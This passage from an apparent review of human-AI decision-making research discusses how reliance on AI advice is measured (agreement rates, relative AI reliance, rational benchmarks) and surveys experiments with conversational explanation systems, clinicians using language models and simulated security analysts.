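Questionnaires predicted behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so the questionnaire explained about 18% of the variation in what people did. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people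 information about how an advisory program worked. People's confidence in the program came closer to its real reliability, but they were hardly more willing to take its advice.

Measuring trust can still be useful. For example, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing explanations only when a user's trust is low, to try to reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance by as much. But even a perfect measure of a user's trust can't show which of the system's answers they accepted.

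Counting decisions gets closer to behaviour. Eckhardt and colleagues list three common measures:

- The *agreement fraction* is how often the final answer matches the AI's.
- The *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's.
- The *weight of advice* is for numerical estimates, and equals (final − initial)/(advice − initial). Someone who values an apartment at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

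Papers calculate even these simple measures differently. Some researchers divide the number of switches by all cases, while a formula listed by Campagner et al. (2026) divides it by the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the earlier example with 100 cases and 34 disagreements, a person who switched 17 times would score 17% by the first method and 50% by the second. A bigger problem is that none of the three measures takes account of the right answer.

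### Ten decisions

Schoeffer and colleagues show how much an agreement rate can hide. Suppose a person makes ten decisions with two possible answers each. The AI is right on seven, and the person follows it on seven. That sounds ideal, but the result depends on which seven:

| Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
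| 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each piece of wrong advice that the person follows adds two wrong decisions, because they must then override a piece of right advice to keep the number they follow at seven. A person who chose at random which seven to follow would get 5.8 decisions right on average, fewer than the AI's seven. They would also have an 18% chance of getting at least eight right, so in a test this short, it is easy to mistake luck for skill.

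With many decisions, if the AI's accuracy is *a* (above 50%) and the person follows a share *f* of its advice, the person's accuracy can be anywhere between

|*f* + *a* − 1| and 1 − |*f* − *a*|.

When an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its advice, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. When both figures are 90%, it can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. A more accurate AI also leaves less room for overriding. To beat an AI with accuracy *a*, a person must follow more than 2*a* − 1 of its advice, which is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Someone who overrides a quarter of the more accurate AI's advice can't beat it, even if they catch every error.

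### Measuring from the person's first answer

An agreement rate also can't show whether the advice changed anything. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these on which the person switched to the right answer.
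- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these on which the person kept the right answer.

In the notation used earlier, these are 1 − *u* and 1 − *o*. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, so they miss some real benefits. For example, people in Chen, Liao and colleagues' experiment found right answers after both they and the AI had been wrong, and neither measure would count those answers.

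Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw highlighted words.

| | AI's answer only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
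| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting made people more likely to switch to right answers, while the small fall in self-reliance could be due to chance. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change. People who saw only the AI's answer kept their right answers mainly because they rarely switched at all. They switched to the AI's answer on 29.6% of the cases where it would have corrected them and on 28.1% of those where it would have misled them. These similar rates count against Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

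The two measures are therefore most informative together. Someone who switches at random on any fixed share of disagreements has scores that add up to 100%. The scores here add up to 101% without highlighting and 108% with it, so highlighting may have made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad. The accuracy figures also suggest this, because the AI was right on just half of these reviews, and following it more often at random would not have raised accuracy.

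*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how a single combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead. Adding explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that people had become better at telling the two apart.

### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

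Schemmer and colleagues' measures require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues used this same requirement as one of their cognitive forcing rules to change reliance, so researchers who use the measures may find less over-reliance than the same people would show at work.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje et al. (2026) found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it only on some cases reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, answering before seeing the model's prediction also seemed to help people correct its mistakes.

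One way to avoid this problem is to have people judge all the cases alone, then judge them again with the AI. They no longer see the advice seconds after committing to an answer, although they may remember some of their earlier answers. Researchers can also have one group work alone and another work with advice. This is closer to real work, but it shows only how often advice changes answers overall, not whose answers it changed. The problem mostly goes away if the workplace where the AI will be used already requires a first reading, as in much of mammography.

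### An ideal decision-maker

Case-by-case counts can also suggest the wrong remedy. In the example with 100 cases, one person lost more cases to over-reliance (9) than to under-reliance (4.4), but would have scored higher by always following the AI. Unless they could get better at spotting its errors, they should have relied on it more.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, try to resolve this contradiction. They build on Fok and Weld's distinction between judging reliance by how the advice turned out and judging it by what the person could reasonably expect. By the second standard, following an AI that is right 95% of the time is sensible even when its advice turns out to be wrong.

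Their standard is an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often each is right on cases like this one. For every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker works out which answer is more likely to be right and picks it. To see how this works, suppose the 34 disagreements in the earlier example come from two kinds of photograph:

| | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
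|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Blurred | 14 | 4 | 10 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp photographs and the person on blurred ones, and gets 58 + 18 + 10 = 86 right. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the score of the better member working alone, which here is the AI's 80. Combining the two can therefore add at most 6 correct answers.

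Now suppose real people follow the AI on 27 of the 34 disagreements and get 81 right. The ideal follows it on only 20, so by this definition they over-rely. To find out how much that costs, Guo and colleagues ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if they also had to follow the AI 27 times. They would choose the 20 sharp photographs and 7 of the blurred ones, and get about 83 right. This splits the shortfall into two parts:

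- *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too much or too little. Here it is (86 − 83)/6, or 50% of the possible gain.
- *Discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong cases. Here it is (83 − 81)/6, or 33%.

The remaining 17% is the one case by which people beat the AI. Separating the two losses matters because telling people how accurate the AI is might reduce reliance loss, while reducing discrimination loss requires something that distinguishes one case from another. Measuring both losses in points also keeps harmless departures from looking serious. For example, if the person and the AI were equally likely to be right on every disagreement, any level of reliance would work equally well.

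Guo and colleagues applied this to three earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from people's answers. The experiment could hardly have produced complementarity, whichever display people saw.

The result for Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions is more surprising. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the researchers had suspected, but this explained very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations that only made people follow it less often would therefore have hardly helped.

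The size of that loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. Each LSAT question is different, so the data can't show how often the AI is right on similar questions. The main analysis in effect lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes, which sets a standard no real person could meet. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which sets a lower standard, and reached the same conclusions.

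In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. In the original paper, accuracy did not clearly differ between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first brought their overall level of reliance closer to the ideal without making them better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

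The framework assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates or cases where people arrive at a third answer. Guo and colleagues also accept that a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

### Three views of the same eight outcomes

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten used what they call the traditional view, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which they call the appropriateness view, and two used the dominance view, which comes from work by Cabitza and colleagues. With a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer that can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes:

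| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
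| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view doesn't use the first column, so researchers can apply it where people see the advice from the start, as in many workplaces. It also includes every final error. But it treats mistakes that people would have made anyway as effects of the AI's influence.

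The appropriateness view isolates the cases where advice could have changed the answer, but it requires a first answer and discards half of the outcomes. It is the most direct of the three views for finding out whether a design changes *o* and *u* separately.

The dominance view keeps all eight outcomes and measures whether the AI's influence did good or harm. Casolin and colleagues note that it expresses this as odds ratios instead of shares. This approach suits fields such as medicine, where it matters a great deal whether a system leads professionals into errors they would not have made alone. Its vocabulary is awkward, though, because correcting a mistake by taking good advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

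The two views can give very different rates for the same behaviour. In the example with 100 cases, a person with *o* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.2 ends up sharing 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers. They also got 8 of these wrong on their own, and they accepted the other 6 from the AI. The traditional view therefore gives 70% over-reliance and 5.5% under-reliance, while the appropriateness view gives 50% and 20%.

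Researchers have also not agreed on the point at which reliance as a whole becomes appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues require complementarity, which this person achieves with a score of 81.6. One formula that Campagner and colleagues list requires perfect scores on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, which hardly anyone would achieve.

### Who takes part, and in what

Better measures can't make up for unsuitable experiments. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and about 45% gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. In a separate review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that research largely neglects realistic decisions.

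*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) argues that people with no stake in a task, such as crowd workers deciding on university admissions or identifying the gender of people in photographs, make less effort than real users would. This could exaggerate over-reliance. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, over-reliance fell when people earned more money for right answers.

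Novices can be suitable participants for some tasks, since ordinary travellers read hotel reviews and most users of a bird-identification app are amateurs. Experiments with professionals also tend to be small, like the one with 12 doctors and trainees who corrected a model's concepts, so they can miss effects that a study of several hundred crowd workers would detect. A simulated AI lets researchers decide exactly when it fails. But it may make errors on different cases than a real model would, and people's ability to catch an error depends heavily on the case.

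The studies varied in both methods and results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which the intervention worsened it and six with no clear effect. They list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions that helped, and highlighted features, similar examples and displays of the AI's uncertainty among those that had no clear effect.

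Some of the apparent successes may depend on what researchers chose to measure. Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance, but only 8 measured under-reliance. If a study doesn't count how often people reject correct advice, any intervention that makes them more suspicious of advice will look successful.

Comparisons between interventions are also scarce. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that existing studies do not test several interventions against one another, so ranking them means comparing experiments with different tasks, people and AIs.

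### When the AI is wrong too often

Experimenters often have the AI make more errors than it would in use, so that they have enough cases to measure reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, so it would have made about two errors on 16 ordinary reviews. A typical participant would have got only one of those two reviews right at first, and one case per person is too few to estimate relative self-reliance. The researchers therefore chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

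That choice reverses the best strategy for a person who can't tell good advice from bad. In the experiment, they would have done best to ignore the AI, because they were right about 55% of the time and the AI only 50%. With ordinary reviews, they should always follow it. The participants did not know how accurate the AI was and received no feedback on the 16 reviews. If participants switched to the AI's answer on 30% of disagreements, they followed it too much for the reviews in the experiment and far too little for ordinary reviews.

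A rough calculation shows how this affects the conclusions. It assumes that people are right 55% of the time alone, that they and the AI make errors independently, and that they would switch as often as they did in the experiment:

| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 86% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 55% |
| With AI's answer | 54% | 64% |
| With AI's answer and highlighted words | 55% | 68% |
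| AI alone | 50% | 86% |

In the experiment, the AI's advice seems nearly useless, although the team slightly outperforms the AI alone. At its ordinary accuracy, the AI helps people considerably, and highlighting adds more than before. But the team then does about 20 points worse than the AI alone, so it might be sensible to let the AI decide.

However, people might not switch equally often in both situations. Frequent errors can make them wary, especially if they find out the right answers, while an AI that is nearly always right may lead them to check less. An experiment with many errors could then underestimate how likely people are to accept any given error at work, even though it shows them more errors than they would see there. Researchers can correct for the number of errors with a calculation like the one above, but they have to vary the error rate to learn how it changes people's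 behaviour.

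## From 2023: conversation between analysts and models

Most earlier experiments gave people one fixed explanation for each case and no way to ask further questions. Language models made it practical to answer such questions in conversation. Researchers then had to find out whether the answers helped people decide when to follow the AI's advice.

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanations of classifiers. Fourteen were doctors who studied models that diagnose disease, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for decisions such as loan approvals. Twenty-five disliked being unable to hold a conversation with the explanation, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on it, and 24 complained that they couldn't tell how accurate the explanation itself was. All but two brought up dialogue before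 the interviewer did.

A mock conversation in the paper illustrates what they wanted. A classifier rates a group of women over 65 as at high risk of lung cancer, mostly because they smoke but also because they live in large cities. The user is surprised that cities matter so much. The system replies that changing this one feature can reverse the prediction for 4 of the 15 women. A fixed chart could include that figure only if its designer had anticipated the question.

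Many interviewees imagined treating the model as a colleague they could ask to explain its decisions. But they already used explanation tools at work, and they were describing what they would like. As with the birdwatchers who used Merlin, the interviews can't show whether questioning the model would improve their decisions.

### From a typed question to a computed answer

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system of this kind for classifiers that use tables of data, such as patients' records. It works in four steps:

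1. The user types a question. For example, what does the model predict for patients over 30, and what would it predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher?
2. A language model translates the question into a formal query. Here the query selects the patients over 30, adds 10 to their BMI and asks for predictions before and after.
3. The software runs the query on the classifier.
4. The software puts the results into sentences written in advance. In this example, the classifier predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the patients as they are and for 69.9% with the higher BMI.

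If the user then asks how important BMI is for "these people", the software looks up the group from the previous question. When a question calls for the most important features, the software runs several versions of LIME and a related method called SHAP. It then picks the explanation whose top features, when altered, change the prediction most.

The language model only translates the user's question into a query, in the second step, and does not judge whether a patient has diabetes. The conversation is most likely to go wrong at this step. The system allows only valid queries, but a valid query can still be the wrong one, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different question. In tests on three datasets, the best language model produced exactly the right query for 63.5% to 76.8% of questions. It did much worse when a question combined operations in a way that did not appear in its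 training data. That model is small and old by current standards, so a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. The replies also restate which group they describe, so a careful user can sometimes notice an error.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that offers similar explanations through menus and charts. Forty-five health workers and 13 machine learning professionals used each system to answer five questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age to the prediction for a certain patient.

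| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions they gave an answer to | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: answers that were right | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions they gave an answer to | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: answers that were right | 62.5% | 100% |

Health workers got about 79% of all the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. About 73% of the health workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the professionals, one of whom preferred to look at the data directly.

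Participants answered questions about the classifier and did not have to diagnose patients. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who understood a model better were no better at catching its mistakes. TalkToModel might help users catch mistakes, because they can ask where the classifier tends to be wrong. For example, it was wrong 62.3% of the time in one group of 53 patients over 30. Such an answer draws on the correct labels, which most explanations lack, according to Chen, Feng and colleagues.

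### Two kinds of conversation

A language model can also answer the question itself. In an experiment with LSAT questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ChatGPT-5 chose the answer, gave a probability for each option and wrote the reasons, without a separate classifier.

When a user asks a follow-up question, such as why a patient got a certain prediction, TalkToModel answers by running a computation on the classifier that another program could repeat. If a user asks a chatbot why it suggested a diagnosis, the same model generates more text, which may not describe how it reached the diagnosis.

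But a chatbot's reasons can contain facts about the task, such as which symptoms usually accompany a disease. A doctor can check those facts against the patient or a textbook, which may help her verify the diagnosis in Fok and Weld's sense. The danger is that a chatbot can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

Some systems combine the two. As in TalkToModel, a language model runs explanation software on a classifier, but it then describes the results in its own words.

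### Over-reliance in conversations about loans

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested a combined system along with simpler ones. They asked 306 people to decide whether each of 10 loan applicants was creditworthy, based on 11 facts such as income and credit history. Participants gave their own answer, saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their mind. There were five groups of 61 or 62 people:

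- One group saw only the prediction.
- One had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a ranking of the most important features and a tool for changing the application to see a new prediction.
- One got the same five explanations from a scripted chatbot, by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
- One had a version of that chatbot that also compared the explanations with the three features the person had named as most important. This was an attempt at Miller's evaluative AI.
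- One could type any question to an agent based on GPT-4, which ran the same explanation software and wrote its own replies.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

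The last two rows are Schemmer and colleagues' measures, so a low figure for self-reliance means high over-reliance.

The paper's abstract reports that conversation brought better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but in the detailed results neither difference was statistically significant. People who got explanations from the dashboard or either scripted chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable than people who got none. Two other measures of trust, including how competent and reliable people thought the AI was, did not differ significantly between groups.

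The effect on over-reliance was much clearer. When the AI's advice was wrong, people without explanations kept their own correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% of the time with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 agent. The difference between the dashboard and the agent was significant. People with explanations also tended to accept more good advice, which partly offset the harm, but only the scripted chatbot's gain over no explanation was significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all of them were less accurate than the AI, which was right 70% of the time.

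People with the GPT-4 agent spent nearly three times as long on the study as people without explanations, so lack of time doesn't explain the over-reliance. They probably spent much of the extra time on the explanations instead of the application.

The exact figures warrant caution because the AI was wrong on only 3 of the 10 applications. Each person therefore had at most three chances to keep a right answer against wrong advice, and some may have had none. He and colleagues also preregistered their plans for the other four groups but added the GPT-4 agent as a follow-up.

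### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to draw one. Similarly, a person who has asked a chatbot several questions and received clear replies might feel they have examined the AI's prediction thoroughly.

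Two results fit this account. People who reported better understanding, more useful explanations or higher trust tended to over-rely more. The GPT-4 group also did worst on a test of understanding, which compared the three features people said had influenced their decisions with those that most influenced the classifier. But someone who understood how the classifier weighted the features, and disagreed with that weighting, would also do badly on the test.

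The experiment didn't measure the illusion, and other causes are possible. All five methods explained the same classifier, so someone who looked at several may have felt they had heard several arguments for the same answer. The agent's fluent writing could also have persuaded people without making them feel that they understood more.

Researchers could test the account by asking people to rate their understanding after the conversation, predict the classifier's answers for new applicants, and then rate their understanding again. A high first rating, poor predictions and a lower second rating would indicate an illusion. If the illusion causes over-reliance, people who make these predictions before deciding on loans should keep more of their right answers. Having another group read the agent's replies as a fixed page would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the conversation.

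It might also be possible to spot over-reliance while it is happening. As a first step, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) finds that five patterns of user behaviour in conversations are associated with over-reliance.

### Questions instead of answers

Other researchers have designed conversations to make people do more of the reasoning. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some had no help, some saw an AI's explanation, and some saw the relevant information phrased as a question.

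Suppose the statement is that e-scooters cause crime, since crime fell after a town banned them. The explanation might be that the argument is invalid because one event can follow another without being caused by it. The question might be whether a fall in crime after the ban proves that the ban caused it. People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw explanations or had no help.

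The AI in this experiment was always right, so the result can't show whether questions help people reject wrong advice. If the system wrongly classified a sound argument as flawed, its question would presumably make people doubt the argument. The results of *Engaging with AI*, described earlier, are more encouraging on this point.

*Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would ask decision-makers questions instead of giving them recommendations and explanations. The paper offers a taxonomy of such questions, based partly on the Socratic method.

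### Arguing over disagreements

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) let people argue with the AI about particular parts of a decision. Participants predicted whether a US graduate school would admit an applicant. Each person first estimated how much each attribute, such as the applicant's grades, raised or lowered the chance of admission. They then saw the AI's figures. A language model (GPT-3.5) pointed out the largest disagreements and invited them to defend their view or question the AI's. The AI's figures came from a separate classifier, and the language model was instructed to keep its statements consistent with them.

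The AI could also change its mind. The language model scored each of the person's arguments for qualities such as clarity, relevance and logic, which gave a strength *S* between 0 and 1. If *U* is the AI's uncertainty, its new figure for the attribute was

[(1 − *U*) × (AI's figure) + *S* × (person's figure)] / (1 − *U* + *S*).

Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission and the person thinks they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.3 and *S* is 0.35, the AI's figure gets twice the weight of the person's, so the AI lowers its figure from 13 to 7. One weakness is that a clear, well-organised argument for a false conclusion can still move the AI. The AI's second opinion is also less useful as a check once it has moved towards the person's initial opinion.

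The experiment compared 48 people who had these discussions with 51 who saw the AI's prediction and an ordinary explanation after giving their own answer. Another 54 worked alone.

| | Ordinary explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 29% | 32% |
| Trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.52 | 4.47 |
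| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Discussion greatly reduced agreement with the AI's errors. People also failed to follow its correct advice slightly more often, but that increase could be due to chance. Discussion also revealed a bias in the classifier, which added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia. Of the 48 people, 15 noticed this bias. People who saw ordinary explanations were more confident than those who worked alone but no more accurate, which is consistent with an illusion of understanding.

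However, Ma and colleagues chose difficult cases on which the AI was right only half the time, which favours any design that leads people to ignore the AI. People in the discussion group moved very little towards the AI's predictions. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the benefit would disappear once the AI was right about 86% of the time. Each person also judged only four applicants. The discussion group differed from the others in several ways, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the conversation and how much from having to give an opinion on every attribute first.

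Accuracy seemed to rise over the four cases with discussion, which may mean that people were learning. In a month-long study of news headlines, though, people did better with a conversational AI's help but worse without it.

### Exchanging predictions until both sides agree

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) reduce the conversation to an exchange of numbers so that they can prove results about it. A model gives the probability that a patient has a disease, and a doctor replies with her own estimate. They take turns revising their estimates until the two differ by no more than a small amount ε. They then receive the outcome and move on to the next patient. The model has learned from more patients, but the doctor has information that the model lacks, such as how the patient reacts to touch.

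The guarantee depends on a condition called *conversation calibration*. The doctor meets it if, in every round and for every pair of model and doctor estimates, the doctor's estimate matches the share of those patients who have the disease. For example, the disease must be present in 40% of the patients for whom the model estimated 70% and the doctor then replied 40%. The model's replies to the doctor must meet the same condition.

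The condition ensures that each disagreement improves the prediction. On the patients in this example, the model's 70% has an average squared error of 0.33 and the doctor's 40% has one of 0.24. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.4. So whenever a reply differs from the previous number by more than ε, the squared error on those patients falls by more than ε² on average. If the two sides still disagree about a share δ of all patients, the average error over all patients falls by at least δε² in that round. The error is at most 1 to begin with and can't go below 0, so this can happen at most

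1/(δε²)

times. For the two to agree within 10 percentage points on 90% of patients, the limit is 1,000 rounds. That is a worst case, and real conversations could be far shorter. Collina and colleagues also describe a version in which the two sides exchange recommended actions, such as treatments, instead of probabilities. Its limit is 1/(δε), where ε now measures how much worse one action is than another.

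The idea goes back to a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which implies that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly keep disagreeing. Scott Aaronson later showed how quickly they can agree. Conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than perfect rationality.

The condition may still be too strong for people to meet. An algorithm can turn any model into one that approximately meets it, but nothing can do the same for a doctor. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, so their revised probabilities would probably not meet the condition. The proof also assumes a long series of cases whose outcomes both sides learn, while in breast screening a missed cancer may not appear for years. The improvement is also an average, so for any one patient the two sides can agree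 on a prediction worse than either side's first guess.

Two parties can also agree before they have shared everything they know. Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when the results of two tests match, and each result is equally likely to be positive or negative. The doctor sees one test and the model sees the other. Both put the chance of disease at 50% and the conversation ends, although the two results together would show whether the patient has it. A follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), studies how to use agreement to combine the two sides' information.

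*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) lets users set their own rules for an exchange and proves that its algorithm enforces them over a series of conversations. The algorithm does this by controlling which labels are on the AI's short list, so it has some of the same problems as the prediction sets described earlier.

### Clinicians who consult language models

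The first large trials of doctors with chatbots used GPT-4, released in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

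A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, ran from November 2023 to April 2024. It gave 92 physicians five cases on managing a patient's care, such as choosing tests and treatments. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer per case, which may explain some of the gain. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, so it is hard to say why only one found a benefit.

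Newer models give much better advice, so these scores are mostly of historical interest. The gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians who used it is still relevant, because better advice doesn't by itself make people more willing to take it or better at noticing when it is wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this more directly, with 46 physicians who made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. On some questions the model's answer or its citations were wrong, and the physicians had no warning. The model made them more accurate but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. It was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for the study, and at that rate physicians who followed it more often could gain more from its right answers than they lost to its errors.

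The form of the model's reply also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with images. Some radiologists had no help, and the others saw a language model's diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2% higher than with no help, 7.2% higher than with the diagnosis alone and 9.7% higher than with the comparison of diagnoses.

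Explanations did better here than in most earlier experiments. The result also differs from Le and colleagues' result with house prices, where people did slightly better with evidence for every option. Radiologists may have been able to check each step against the image, which people can't do with a heatmap. But the reasoning could also have just made them follow the model more, and it's impossible to tell which happened from the accuracy figures alone.

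Other trials have changed when the AI contributes or moved closer to ordinary care. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI assess the case separately before the AI writes a synthesis of the two assessments. This keeps the first opinions independent, but the AI summarises its own disagreement with the clinician. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared care assisted by Google's AMIE model with usual care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* studied an assistant that works during a simulated consultation instead of after it.

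*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) planned for 35 physicians per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 16 percentage points. A trial this small would probably miss a useful benefit like the 6.5 points in the second GPT-4 trial.

### Security and intelligence analysts, real and simulated

Conversational systems seem well suited to security analysts, because investigating an alert usually means asking a series of questions about logs, user accounts and known threats. *A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage system for this work. A classifier handles alerts that resemble its training data, and a human expert receives the rest. If the expert can't decide, they examine the evidence with an AI collaborator.

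On a standard set of network intrusions, the classifier alone scored 33.4%. Passing unfamiliar cases to an expert raised this to 35.2%, and adding the AI collaborator raised it to 96.2%. No human analysts took part; the experts were simulated, and the researchers chose which kinds of intrusion they would recognise. In some further tests, language models served as both the expert and the AI collaborators, and they detected up to 85.7% of intrusions of unfamiliar kinds. These results show how much a team could gain if the collaborator supplied the missing knowledge and the expert used it well, but not whether a tired analyst would notice that the collaborator was wrong.

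A simulated participant that is much better at a task than the people it represents is also a poor guide to how they would use advice. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) repeated Chen, Liao and colleagues' experiment on incomes and professions with language models in place of people. On the profession task, the models were highly accurate without advice, so there was little room for advice to help. People in the original experiment were right only 60% of the time on their own.

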